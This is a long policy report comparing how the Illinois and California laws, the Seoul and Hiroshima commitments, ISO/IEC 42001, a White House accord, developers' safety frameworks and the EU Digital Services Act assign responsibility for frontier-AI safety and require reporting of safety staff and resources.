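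These are responsibility provisions, though weak ones. If one of Larkfield's evaluators reports that the team can't complete the tests promised in the framework, the directors should see the report within the quarter and would struggle to claim later that they didn't know. But the Act doesn't make any particular director responsible for the problem or require the board to hire anyone. An evaluator who merely thinks the team is too small might not be able to use the channel, because understaffing isn't itself a violation. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the channel requirement, because it is in Section 20, but might examine the channel as one of the developer's internal controls.

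The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. As in California and New York, the summaries are confidential and need not mention resources.

The disclosure statement is similar to New York's and must contain "all the information required by" the agency, but developers must renew it every year instead of every two. In New York, a developer could argue that section 1429, which deals separately with additional reporting, would be pointless if the agency could ask about staffing on the registration form. Illinois has no counterpart to that section, so a developer there couldn't make this argument. It could still argue that the legislature wanted only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

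Illinois also requires large frontier developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the other two states don't require this. Software could collect the summaries from every developer, but the Act sets no common fields, so the summaries would include staffing figures only if a company chose to give them.

### Auditor supply and missing standards

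The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. According to NYU Stern, they argued that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The firm suggests that companies with experience in cybersecurity or algorithmic audits could develop the missing expertise.

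Supporters reply that there is time to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half, and NYU Stern expects the law to encourage more people to become auditors. There will also be few audits, because the size thresholds match those of SB 53, which covers five to eight companies by Brookings' estimate. A few competent auditors could audit that many companies, but so small a market may not attract many firms.

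The lack of standards is a more serious problem when auditing resources. NYU Stern replies that an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without settling which safety benchmarks are right. An auditor could check a promise to have 50 evaluators this way, but not whether five are enough at a company that made no promise about numbers. The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no measure of adequate staffing. NYU Stern suggests that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. If the guidance stated that empowerment includes staff, budget and computing power, auditors would at least examine the same things.

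### California's laws on auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency will designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation must report annually, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation.

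An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a commission to write standards for AI audits, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes that commission. Another earlier version would have required the organisations' annual reports to address "the adequacy of existing evaluation resources". The official digest of the final law does not mention resources.

The second law, AB 1405, concerns the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An April 2025 version would have created an enrolment process through the same agency and set minimum standards for AI audits under state laws (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). Lawmakers also worked on limiting the movement of staff between auditors and the companies they audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly (California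 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*).

SB 53 doesn't require audits, so California is preparing to oversee auditors whom frontier developers there don't yet have to hire. In Illinois, an auditor could still cite a California designation as evidence of competence, and the working groups' standards could become part of the "best practices" that Illinois auditors must follow. But the agency's deadline under SB 813 is the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have to start without those standards.

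## International and voluntary commitments on roles and resources

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two years before Illinois enacted its audit law. In these voluntary commitments, 16 AI companies promised to assign "sufficient resources" to managing severe risks. Three other voluntary instruments address similar topics: a G7 code of conduct with a questionnaire attached, an international standard for managing AI, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

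### The Seoul commitments

In paragraph VI of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), companies undertake to carry out the commitments in the first five paragraphs, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". Those commitments are to assess severe risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they will stay below them, plan for models that reach them, and "continually invest" in their ability to do all this.

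Paragraph VI therefore covers both responsibilities and resources. The words "to do so" mean that a company has enough resources if it can do what it promised in paragraphs I to V. Like "appropriate" in the EU Code, "sufficient" has no set amount, and the company is the first to judge whether it has enough. The text also doesn't list kinds of resources, whereas the Code names people, money, computing power and information.

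Under paragraph VII, companies will "provide public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI, which include the promise about resources. Taken literally, this commits companies to telling the public how they have resourced their safety work, which neither the EU Code nor the three state laws require. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit, but they should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. A safety team's total headcount would rarely qualify for either exception. But paragraph VII sets no format, unit or date, so a company could argue that a sentence about its "dedicated team" was transparent enough.

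Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. Meta signed these commitments but later declined to sign the EU Code.

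Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI among the companies that had not yet published one, and noted that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.

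These counts don't show whether a company gave its framework enough resources. To judge that, a reviewer would need the figures that paragraph VII lets companies omit.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted its 11-action code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that year. Action 5 covers governance and risk management policies. Under Action 8, developers should prioritise research on safety risks and investment in effective safeguards, but the code sets no amount for that investment.

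The questionnaire built on the code is more relevant to effort reporting, because every participant gets the same questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched it in February 2025 and publishes the answers. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first round. The OECD replaced that version in May 2026. The table compares the questions closest to roles and resources in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* and its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

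| Subject | First version (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Free text on how the organisation has built AI risk management into its governance | Tick boxes for the board, executives, committees and others; free text on who advises, who decides and who is finally accountable |
| Staff | Free text on whether and how staff receive training | The same, plus the team or role that oversees secure testing |
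| Research and investment | Free text on research and investment in safety, security and other fields | Tick boxes for fields; free text on main initiatives, such as "dedicated safety teams" |
| Staff time and spending | No question | Optional estimate for "compliance activities" |

Anthropic and OpenAI both published answers to the first version on 15 April 2025. On governance, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) stated that the company's status as a public benefit corporation aligned its governance with its mission, and referred readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. The report said that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and learn about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy during onboarding. On research and investment, it listed five sections of the Hub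 but gave no budget or team size.

Answers that refer readers to another source can also change in substance without anyone editing them. Anthropic wrote that it updates the Hub with each model release, so a reader who follows the reference a year later may find different information from what was there in April 2025.

OpenAI wrote long answers on testing and included a figure that the question did not ask for. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model over several months, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). These details are informative about effort, but they cover only one model and its outside testers, and OpenAI did not state how many hours the testers worked. Anthropic answered the same question with a reference to its Hub, so the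 two answers do not show which company tested more.

The rest of the first round was just as uneven. Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. They concluded that the format's flexibility "limits comparability", though it also allowed very different organisations to take part, including three with fewer than ten employees. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025), a comment on the OECD's own analysis of 20 reports, also attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured form.

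Some may not welcome reports that are easier to compare. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports. Staffing figures would make such rankings easy to produce, whether or not the OECD published rankings itself.

Researchers could use the tick boxes in version 2.0 to count how many developers report board oversight, but not to measure how much oversight there is, since a developer whose board reviews safety every month can tick the same box as one whose board hears a single presentation a year. The answers on company size would be no more precise, because the largest category, "250 or more employees", would include every major frontier developer and many companies that train no models.

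Only the optional question at the end of the transparency section asks for amounts. It asks organisations to estimate "total staff time and annual expenses" for compliance activities, but the form doesn't define these activities. They might include only the work of filling in the questionnaire, or everything a company does to meet its legal obligations, including on privacy and copyright. Safety tests that a developer runs for its own reasons might not count. The form also has no separate fields for hours, currency or reporting year.

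The OECD may only want to know how burdensome reporting is. If so, a low figure would be good news, though it would be worrying in a report on safety effort. Companies that thought the question was about burden would have reason to count as little as possible, and readers looking for evidence of safety effort could easily misinterpret the result.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch, according to the OECD (2026). They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had not pledged, although organisations can submit reports at any time and Anthropic and Google took part in the first round. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analysis.

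The accuracy of the answers depends largely on the companies. The first form had them confirm that their answers were truthful to the best of their knowledge. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. The OECD would need access to a company's records to confirm any staffing figure it published.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The OECD questionnaire also lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that organisations can report using. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. An organisation can follow the standard on its own or pay a certification body to audit its compliance.

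Clause 5.3, a responsibility provision, requires top management to assign responsibility and authority for the relevant roles, including the role of reporting to top management on how well the management system performs. Clause 7.1, a resource provision, requires the organisation to determine for itself what resources the management system needs and to provide them. Clause 7.2 requires the people whose work affects the organisation's AI performance to be competent. None of these clauses sets an amount of resources.

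An annex to the standard lists controls, some of which call for the organisation to document the data, tools, computing resources and people it uses over an AI system's life cycle, including the people's competences. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The standard is more specific on this point than the EU Code, which requires no such inventory.

Such an inventory would be a useful starting point for effort reporting, but it wouldn't separate safety work from the rest. It covers the engineers who build and operate a system as well as the people who test it for dangerous abilities. The auditor may inspect the inventory, but the organisation doesn't have to publish it.

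Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer with five evaluators, obtains a certificate for its customer-service chatbot. An organisation sets the scope of its own management system, so the certificate might not cover the team that trains Larkfield's frontier models. If it did, the auditor would ask whether Larkfield had determined what resources it needed and provided them. Larkfield could show a document concluding that it needed five evaluators, along with the personnel records of all five. An auditor who found a backlog of unfinished tests could challenge that conclusion, but the standard sets no staffing level to compare it with.

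A certificate therefore shows that an auditor, working from a sample of records and interviews, found that the management system met the standard within the stated scope. It doesn't establish that the company's models are safe or that its safety team is large enough. The standard applies to organisations of every size and type, including many that only use AI, and doesn't prescribe the tests for biological weapons or loss of control that frontier developers run. A ticked box in the OECD form is weaker evidence still, because a company can use the standard without being certified.

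### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes:

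- "robust internal controls" to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways
- an internal team, which the company must "empower", to ensure that the controls work and that problems are fixed
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are operating as intended
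- an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors

The last three clauses mainly assign responsibility. The board clause is stricter than its counterpart in the EU Code, which also accepts a suitable independent body other than a board committee. "Empower" is as open to interpretation here as in Illinois's audit law, so a company could claim to have empowered two people by giving them the right to inspect everything. None of the four clauses sets a team size, budget or minimum testing period, or requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

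The auditor also only has to check whether controls operate as intended. Suppose Larkfield signed the accord and designed a control under which one employee reviews a weekly sample of its agents' activity. If the employee reviews the sample every week, the control operates as intended, even if the sample is far too small to catch a serious incident. To examine whether the control was adequate, the auditor would have to go beyond the accord's wording.

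The accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls this part of the deal a "giant loophole". She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Her question is still fair, because the clause does not define independence, whereas Illinois's law at least bars financial ties between auditor and developer.

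Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Kumari notes that it is not a new law. State law could still give it some indirect effect, since a large frontier developer that falsely claimed to have set up the board committee might violate SB 53's ban on false statements.

The federal government's later steps have mostly concerned its own work. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would put the report in early February 2027. Crowell & Moring list companies among the groups it will consult but describe no role for it in checking whether they keep the accord's promises. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to define an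 empowered team or agree on how to count its staff. They also acknowledged in the accord that governments might later have good reason to require the four layers by law.

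## What developers have published about safety responsibilities and resources

Most large Western developers have published a document on how they manage severe risks, and at least one developer has written one specifically for SB 53. Outsiders can often learn from these documents who is in charge of risk, but they have had much less success finding out how many people and how much computing power that person has.

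### Who answers for risk at each developer

The 12 frameworks METR counted in December 2025 include those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Some have changed since. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a promise therefore needs to know which version applied at the time.

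The most systematic outside review is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Seven experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent the companies a survey with questions about their safety teams. The table combines the published documents, the reviewers' findings and the survey answers.

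| Developer | Published document | Who answers for severe risk | Survey answer on safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (2026); Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, with a February 2026 version) | Responsible Scaling Officer, under an earlier version of the policy | Four named teams "and more"; no number |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (as of December 2025) | Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leadership can override | Eight sub-teams and projects, two leaders; no number |
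| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (2026) | Reviewers found no clear decision-making authority | Entry appears blank |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (by July 2026) | Chief AI Officer and, under that person, a Director of Alignment and Risk | Two named teams; no number |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Reviewers found no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a deployment decision | Did not respond |
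| Mistral AI | No full framework | No published governance structure | Did not respond |

The index doesn't cover Microsoft, which has a Frontier Governance Framework, or Amazon, which has a Frontier Model Safety Framework. Mistral AI has signed the EU Code, so it may have sent the AI Office an unpublished framework.

These roles differ in how independent they are from the people who build and sell the models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a launch, but the company's leaders can overrule it, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that they give up this power. The institute's reviewers also want Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, because they could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without top management's agreement. Google, which has signed the EU Code, may already have an executive who monitors risk independently of research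 and products, but an outsider can't confirm this from the material the reviewers had.

Anthropic's dedicated role, the Responsible Scaling Officer, predates SB 53. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to keeping this role and to giving staff an anonymous way to tell the officer about possible breaches. In a later version, Anthropic calls its governance commitments "similar to those in our previous RSP".

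Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53, and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. It says only that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". A promise made only in the voluntary policy would probably be as hard to enforce in California as a promise in a blog post.

The survey also asked how far each company had put its framework into practice. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented version 3.1, while Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented". OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", the lowest option for a company with a published framework. That answer could matter in California, though a framework may describe future steps. OpenAI didn't identify the unfinished parts in its answer.

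### Meta's promise of sufficient resources

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Director of Alignment and Risk carries out risk assessments, prepares reports on new models and updates the framework. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must provide enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment".

Meta declined to sign the EU Code, but its sentence on resources covers three of the four kinds in the Code's Measure 8.2, leaving out access to information. Meta also sets a higher standard than the Code by promising enough resources for the state of the art. The Code requires Signatories to have "appropriate" resources, which can mean no more than best practice requires. If this document is Meta's frontier AI framework under SB 53, as its contents suggest, the promise is binding in California.

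It would still be hard to enforce, because the sentence gives no amount. The Attorney General would have to establish what state-of-the-art risk assessment requires, then show that the Director could not do it with the people and computing power available. This would be clear if the Director had no computing time and Meta therefore skipped a test that other developers run routinely, but most shortages would be less obvious.

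Another weakness is that the Chief AI Officer supplies the Director's resources, supervises the Director and approves deployments. If that officer also leads model development, as the title suggests, the same person decides whether scarce computing power goes to training the next model or testing the current one. METR's example framework, discussed below, separates these jobs. Meta has other checks, including board oversight and a separate governance function that reviews its risk management and has "sufficient access and resources". But under the reporting channel that Meta is developing, an employee's complaint that the Director's team is too small would also go to the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for the team's resources.

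Meta's promise to publish a preparedness report with each frontier model release, closed or open, would be more useful to outsiders. The report will describe the "time and resources spent" on evaluations and the access that internal and external evaluators received. The EU Code requires a similar description in the Model Report, but only the AI Office is sure to see it.

This promise is also easier to check than the one about sufficient resources. Anyone can see whether a preparedness report has a passage on time and resources, and an Attorney General could act if the passage were missing, without first defining the state of the art. However, Meta chooses the unit, so readers may not be able to compare one report with the next.

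### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU Code and, since November 2025, on SB 53. METR put it in the public domain, so companies can copy it. METR calls it illustrative and does not recommend it as a model of good practice, but it shows what an experienced evaluator thought a company might write about resources.

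In the August 2025 version, the section headed "Allocation of appropriate resources" was hardly longer than the Code's own provision on resources. Management would oversee resources "proportionate to systemic risk levels", which the section listed without further detail as human resources, financial resources, access to necessary information and knowledge, and computational resources.

The November version expands two of the four. Staff must have the skills, training and domain knowledge for their assigned responsibilities, a test that METR took from guidance by the US standards agency NIST. Access to information now includes the answers to ten groups of questions, such as:

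- whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows
- whether its models could sabotage safety research or security
- whether a small group of employees could gain control of very powerful systems
- what share of its computing power goes to projects that are secret even within the company

Independent outsiders would help answer these questions at least once a quarter. Employees could comment anonymously on the resulting report, and the company would share it with its board and government bodies. This would make access to information much more concrete, because a risk officer who had never received an answer about secret projects could point to the omission.

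The November text still lists money and computing power only as headings, with no amounts. A company that adopted it word for word could give its risk team $1 million or $100 million.

| Subject | METR's November 2025 example | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors risk | A chief risk officer or similar executive with no responsibility for research or products | A Director of Alignment and Risk who reports to the Chief AI Officer |
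| Standard | Appropriate and proportionate to the level of risk | Sufficient for state-of-the-art work |
| Staff | Relevant skills, training and knowledge | "Human" resources |
| Money and computing power | Listed, with no amount | Listed, with no amount |
| Information | Ten groups of questions, with outside help every quarter | Not in the sentence on the Director's resources |

METR's notes interpret the high-level description required in a Signatory's Framework as covering Commitments 2 to 6. On that reading, a Signatory would not have to discuss resources in its Framework, because the rule on resources is in Commitment 8. The Code's glossary supports a broader reading, but a company that preferred not to describe its safety budget could cite METR's interpretation.

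The example is much more precise on other subjects. In a model report, the developer would state the time and resources it spent on evaluations. In a quarterly report on the internal use of its models, it would state how many staff had access to each unreleased model. It would also compare its spending on experiments designed mainly by people with that on experiments designed mainly by AI, and give the cost of running AI assistants as a share of researchers' salaries.

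These figures would help a regulator see how much of the company's research AI has taken over, but not how much effort the company puts into safety. However, a developer would need much the same records to measure either. A company that can calculate the share of its computing power used for secret projects should be able to calculate the share used for safety tests, once it has defined what counts as a safety test.

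The August version also gives a figure for effort. Before releasing a model that could help with biological weapons, the developer would verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" could not find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats the model's safeguards across many requests. METR ties the hours to a result, so a company whose testers found such a jailbreak would not meet the requirement, however many hours they logged.

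### Figures that developers volunteered

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a specific amount of resources for safety work. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His remark suggests that OpenAI fell short of its promise, but he didn't say what share the team received.

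Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the 20% figure would have been a misleading guide to its priorities. It applied only to the computing power secured by mid-2023, and developers' computing power has grown rapidly since. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power when it promises a safety team 20% of it over four years. The team is due 20 units, an average of five a year. If the company uses 500 units in the third year, five units is 1% of that year's total.

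OpenAI also made the promise in an announcement, so even a law like SB 53 would not have obliged the company to keep it.

More recently, Anthropic stated in August 2026 that about 150 product engineers had moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. This is a large number of people to take off product work, and the move had already happened when the company reported it. The figure is a change in staffing, however, so its significance depends on how many people did the work before, since 150 more people would transform a team of 50 but not one of 1,000.

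The 150 is also not broken down among security, reliability and privacy, so a reader can't tell whether 120 went to security or only 20. Security work can protect a model from theft, which is part of managing catastrophic risk, but reliability often means keeping a service running for paying customers, and privacy concerns a different kind of harm.

The large sums OpenAI cited in its answers to the Future of Life Institute concern its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to health, including curing diseases, and to technical work on "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months, with resilience as a core focus. The money may support safety research and independent testing elsewhere, but the figures don't show what OpenAI spends on assessing its own models. OpenAI's answer also doesn't break the money down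 between health and resilience.

### Asking developers for headcounts

The survey for the 2026 index had 34 questions on whistleblowing, external testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. One asked each company to describe every team working primarily on technical AI safety research and give its approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies to include only researchers and research engineers when reporting how many people work on safety, and to count each person once, under their primary team. It gave examples of safety research, such as dangerous capability evaluations, and asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research. These instructions resolve several problems with the claim that "200 people work on safety". The resulting counts would exclude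 security, policy and legal staff, and might omit an engineer who spends 40% of the week on safety, but they would be roughly comparable across companies that followed the instructions.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five of the nine companies therefore responded, a similar share to the five of eight that Fortune (2025) reported for the previous edition.

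Only Z.ai gave a headcount, reporting "10+" people in its Safety Center, which works on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and other immediate product safety. The figure excludes longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving their sizes.

A list of teams is a poor substitute for staff numbers, because a company can divide 60 researchers into three teams or ten. OpenAI named eight sub-teams and projects, including dangerous capability evaluations and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Anthropic named four teams. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI does twice as much safety work.

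General secrecy doesn't fully explain the missing numbers, since OpenAI gave the institute unflattering answers to other questions. It said that external safety tests had finished only after the model was broadly deployed internally, and that no written policy required it to notify outside authorities when a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. Companies may regard headcounts as more sensitive because rivals could learn from them or reporters could quickly use them to rank companies. They may also lack an agreed internal figure. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

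The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) already included nine survey questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, so companies have had time to get used to the subject. Participation was voluntary, and the institute had little to offer in return. Companies can improve their grade by responding, since survey engagement is one of the index's 37 indicators, but that incentive was evidently too weak to get them to report headcounts.

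Outsiders can only estimate how many people work on AI safety. The opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which implies a few hundred at most. Olson called the underlying estimate rough, and such estimates depend heavily on who counts as a safety worker. Even an accurate total for the industry would not show whether one developer had three times as many evaluators as another.

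### What the laws have changed

Anthropic's documents are the best evidence that much of this practice predates the law. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023, two years before Newsom signed SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

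On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said much of the plan evolved from practices it had followed for years. The timing suggests that the law prompted Anthropic to publish the plan and made some of its older practices legally binding. Anthropic supported the bill and had a reason to present the law as a modest step, so its account may understate how much other developers had to change.

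Meta's framework shows a clearer effect of SB 53. The company is developing a channel for employees to report, anonymously if they choose, any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, and will regularly update whoever made the report. Meta will also send authorities summaries of risks from internal use, as appropriate, and give reasons when it redacts a published report. These commitments closely follow the law, which probably prompted them.

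SB 53 can't explain Meta's promise of sufficient resources in the same way, because the law doesn't require them. The EU Code is a more plausible influence because it has a similar list of resources, although Meta rejected the Code. Meta may also have adopted the language for its own reasons.

METR revised its example framework in November 2025, partly to match SB 53. According to its changelog, METR added a section on reports about internal use for that purpose and significantly changed the sections on risk selection, model reports, public documentation and incident response. METR also expanded the section on resources, but it drew those additions from NIST's guidance and its own earlier work on what companies should disclose, and the changelog does not list them among the changes made for SB 53.

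Some developers weakened their commitments while these laws were coming into force. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. SB 53 may have contributed by making it riskier to publish promises. But some of the companies linked these changes to what competitors do, which would have influenced them without any law.

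Some effects may also be visible to regulators but not in the public record. Officials at the AI Office see unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports, so they may already know how many evaluators some developers employ, if those developers included the number or the officials asked for it.

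## The EU Digital Services Act: a law that requires staffing figures

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies that run the largest online platforms in the EU, such as TikTok, Meta and X, to publish figures every six months on the people they assign to content moderation, which means finding and dealing with posts that are illegal or break the platform's own rules. By contrast, most AI developers declined to give the Future of Life Institute a headcount. The DSA also has general duties on resources, much like those in the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

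### Articles 41 and 42

Both articles apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates largely by their number of monthly users in the EU. Article 41, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires each of these companies to set up a compliance function, meaning one or more compliance officers who work independently of its operations. The function must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources" to monitor whether the company complies with the Act. Its head reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. None of the four conditions in Measure 8.1 of the AI Code gives a risk officer similar protection.

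Article 41 also requires the management body to devote sufficient time to risk management and ensure that "adequate resources" go to managing the company's systemic risks, which under the DSA include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. Like "appropriate" in the AI Code, "adequate" is not defined as a specific amount.

Article 42(2) requires very large platforms, though not search engines, to specify the human resources they dedicate to moderating their EU service, broken down by each applicable official EU language. The figures include the people who handle reports of illegal content and complaints about moderation decisions. Platforms must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. Article 42 lets a company remove confidential information from its published risk assessments and audit reports, but this exception does not cover the staffing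 figures.

The figures don't fully match the duties in Article 41. Platforms report how many moderators they have but not how many compliance officers, so outsiders can't use the figures to judge whether the compliance function has sufficient resources. The figures are better evidence of whether a platform meets its duty to resource risk management, but moderation is only one way to reduce risk. Engineers who redesign a recommendation system to show fewer harmful videos to children would probably not appear in the count.

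### The first reports

Seventeen very large platforms and two search engines published their first reports by the deadline of 6 November 2023, with no common form to follow. *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), a review by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), compared how six companies reported on their moderators.

| Company | What it reported | Obstacle to comparison |
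|---|---|---|
| X | 2,294 moderators, with skills in 13 languages, 11 of them official EU languages | The team worked worldwide, and X listed all 2,294 as English speakers |
| Google | Separate figures for five products in all 24 official EU languages | Google warned against adding the figures, because the sum might not match the number of individual moderators |
| Meta and TikTok | Figures for the official EU languages | Moderators outside the EU also contributed in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese |
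| LinkedIn | Figures for 11 official EU languages | It left out English |
| Snapchat | "Language support" in 24 languages, 12 of them official in the EU | The page did not mention content moderation |

A reader could not use these reports to rank the six companies by moderation staff. Nor could a reader tell from a missing figure alone whether a company had no moderators for a language or had some and did not count them. LinkedIn gave no figure for 13 official languages, but explained that its website supported only 12 of the 24.

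### The Commission's template

After assessing the first reports, the Commission decided to require a template and invited comments until 24 January 2024, according to EU Reporter. It adopted the template in November 2024. Platforms had to collect data under the new rules from 1 July 2025, and their first reports using the template were due by the end of February 2026, more than two years after the first free-form reports.

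The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the template and its instructions. The main rules for counting moderators are:

- The platform reports its own employees separately from external moderators, who must work for a company outside its corporate group.
- It gives total numbers in full-time equivalents.
- A moderator counts towards a language only with at least level B2, the upper-intermediate level on the standard European scale.
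- A moderator who knows several languages counts once for each language but only once in the total.
- The platform enters a zero if it has no moderators for a language, and leaves a row blank only if the row doesn't apply to it.

Suppose a team has one full-time employee who reads German, French and English, two half-time employees who read only German, and one full-time contractor who reads only English. In full-time equivalents, the platform reports two internal moderators and one external moderator, three in total. If it counts people in the language rows, it enters three for German, one for French and two for English. Adding up those rows gives six, twice the reported total.

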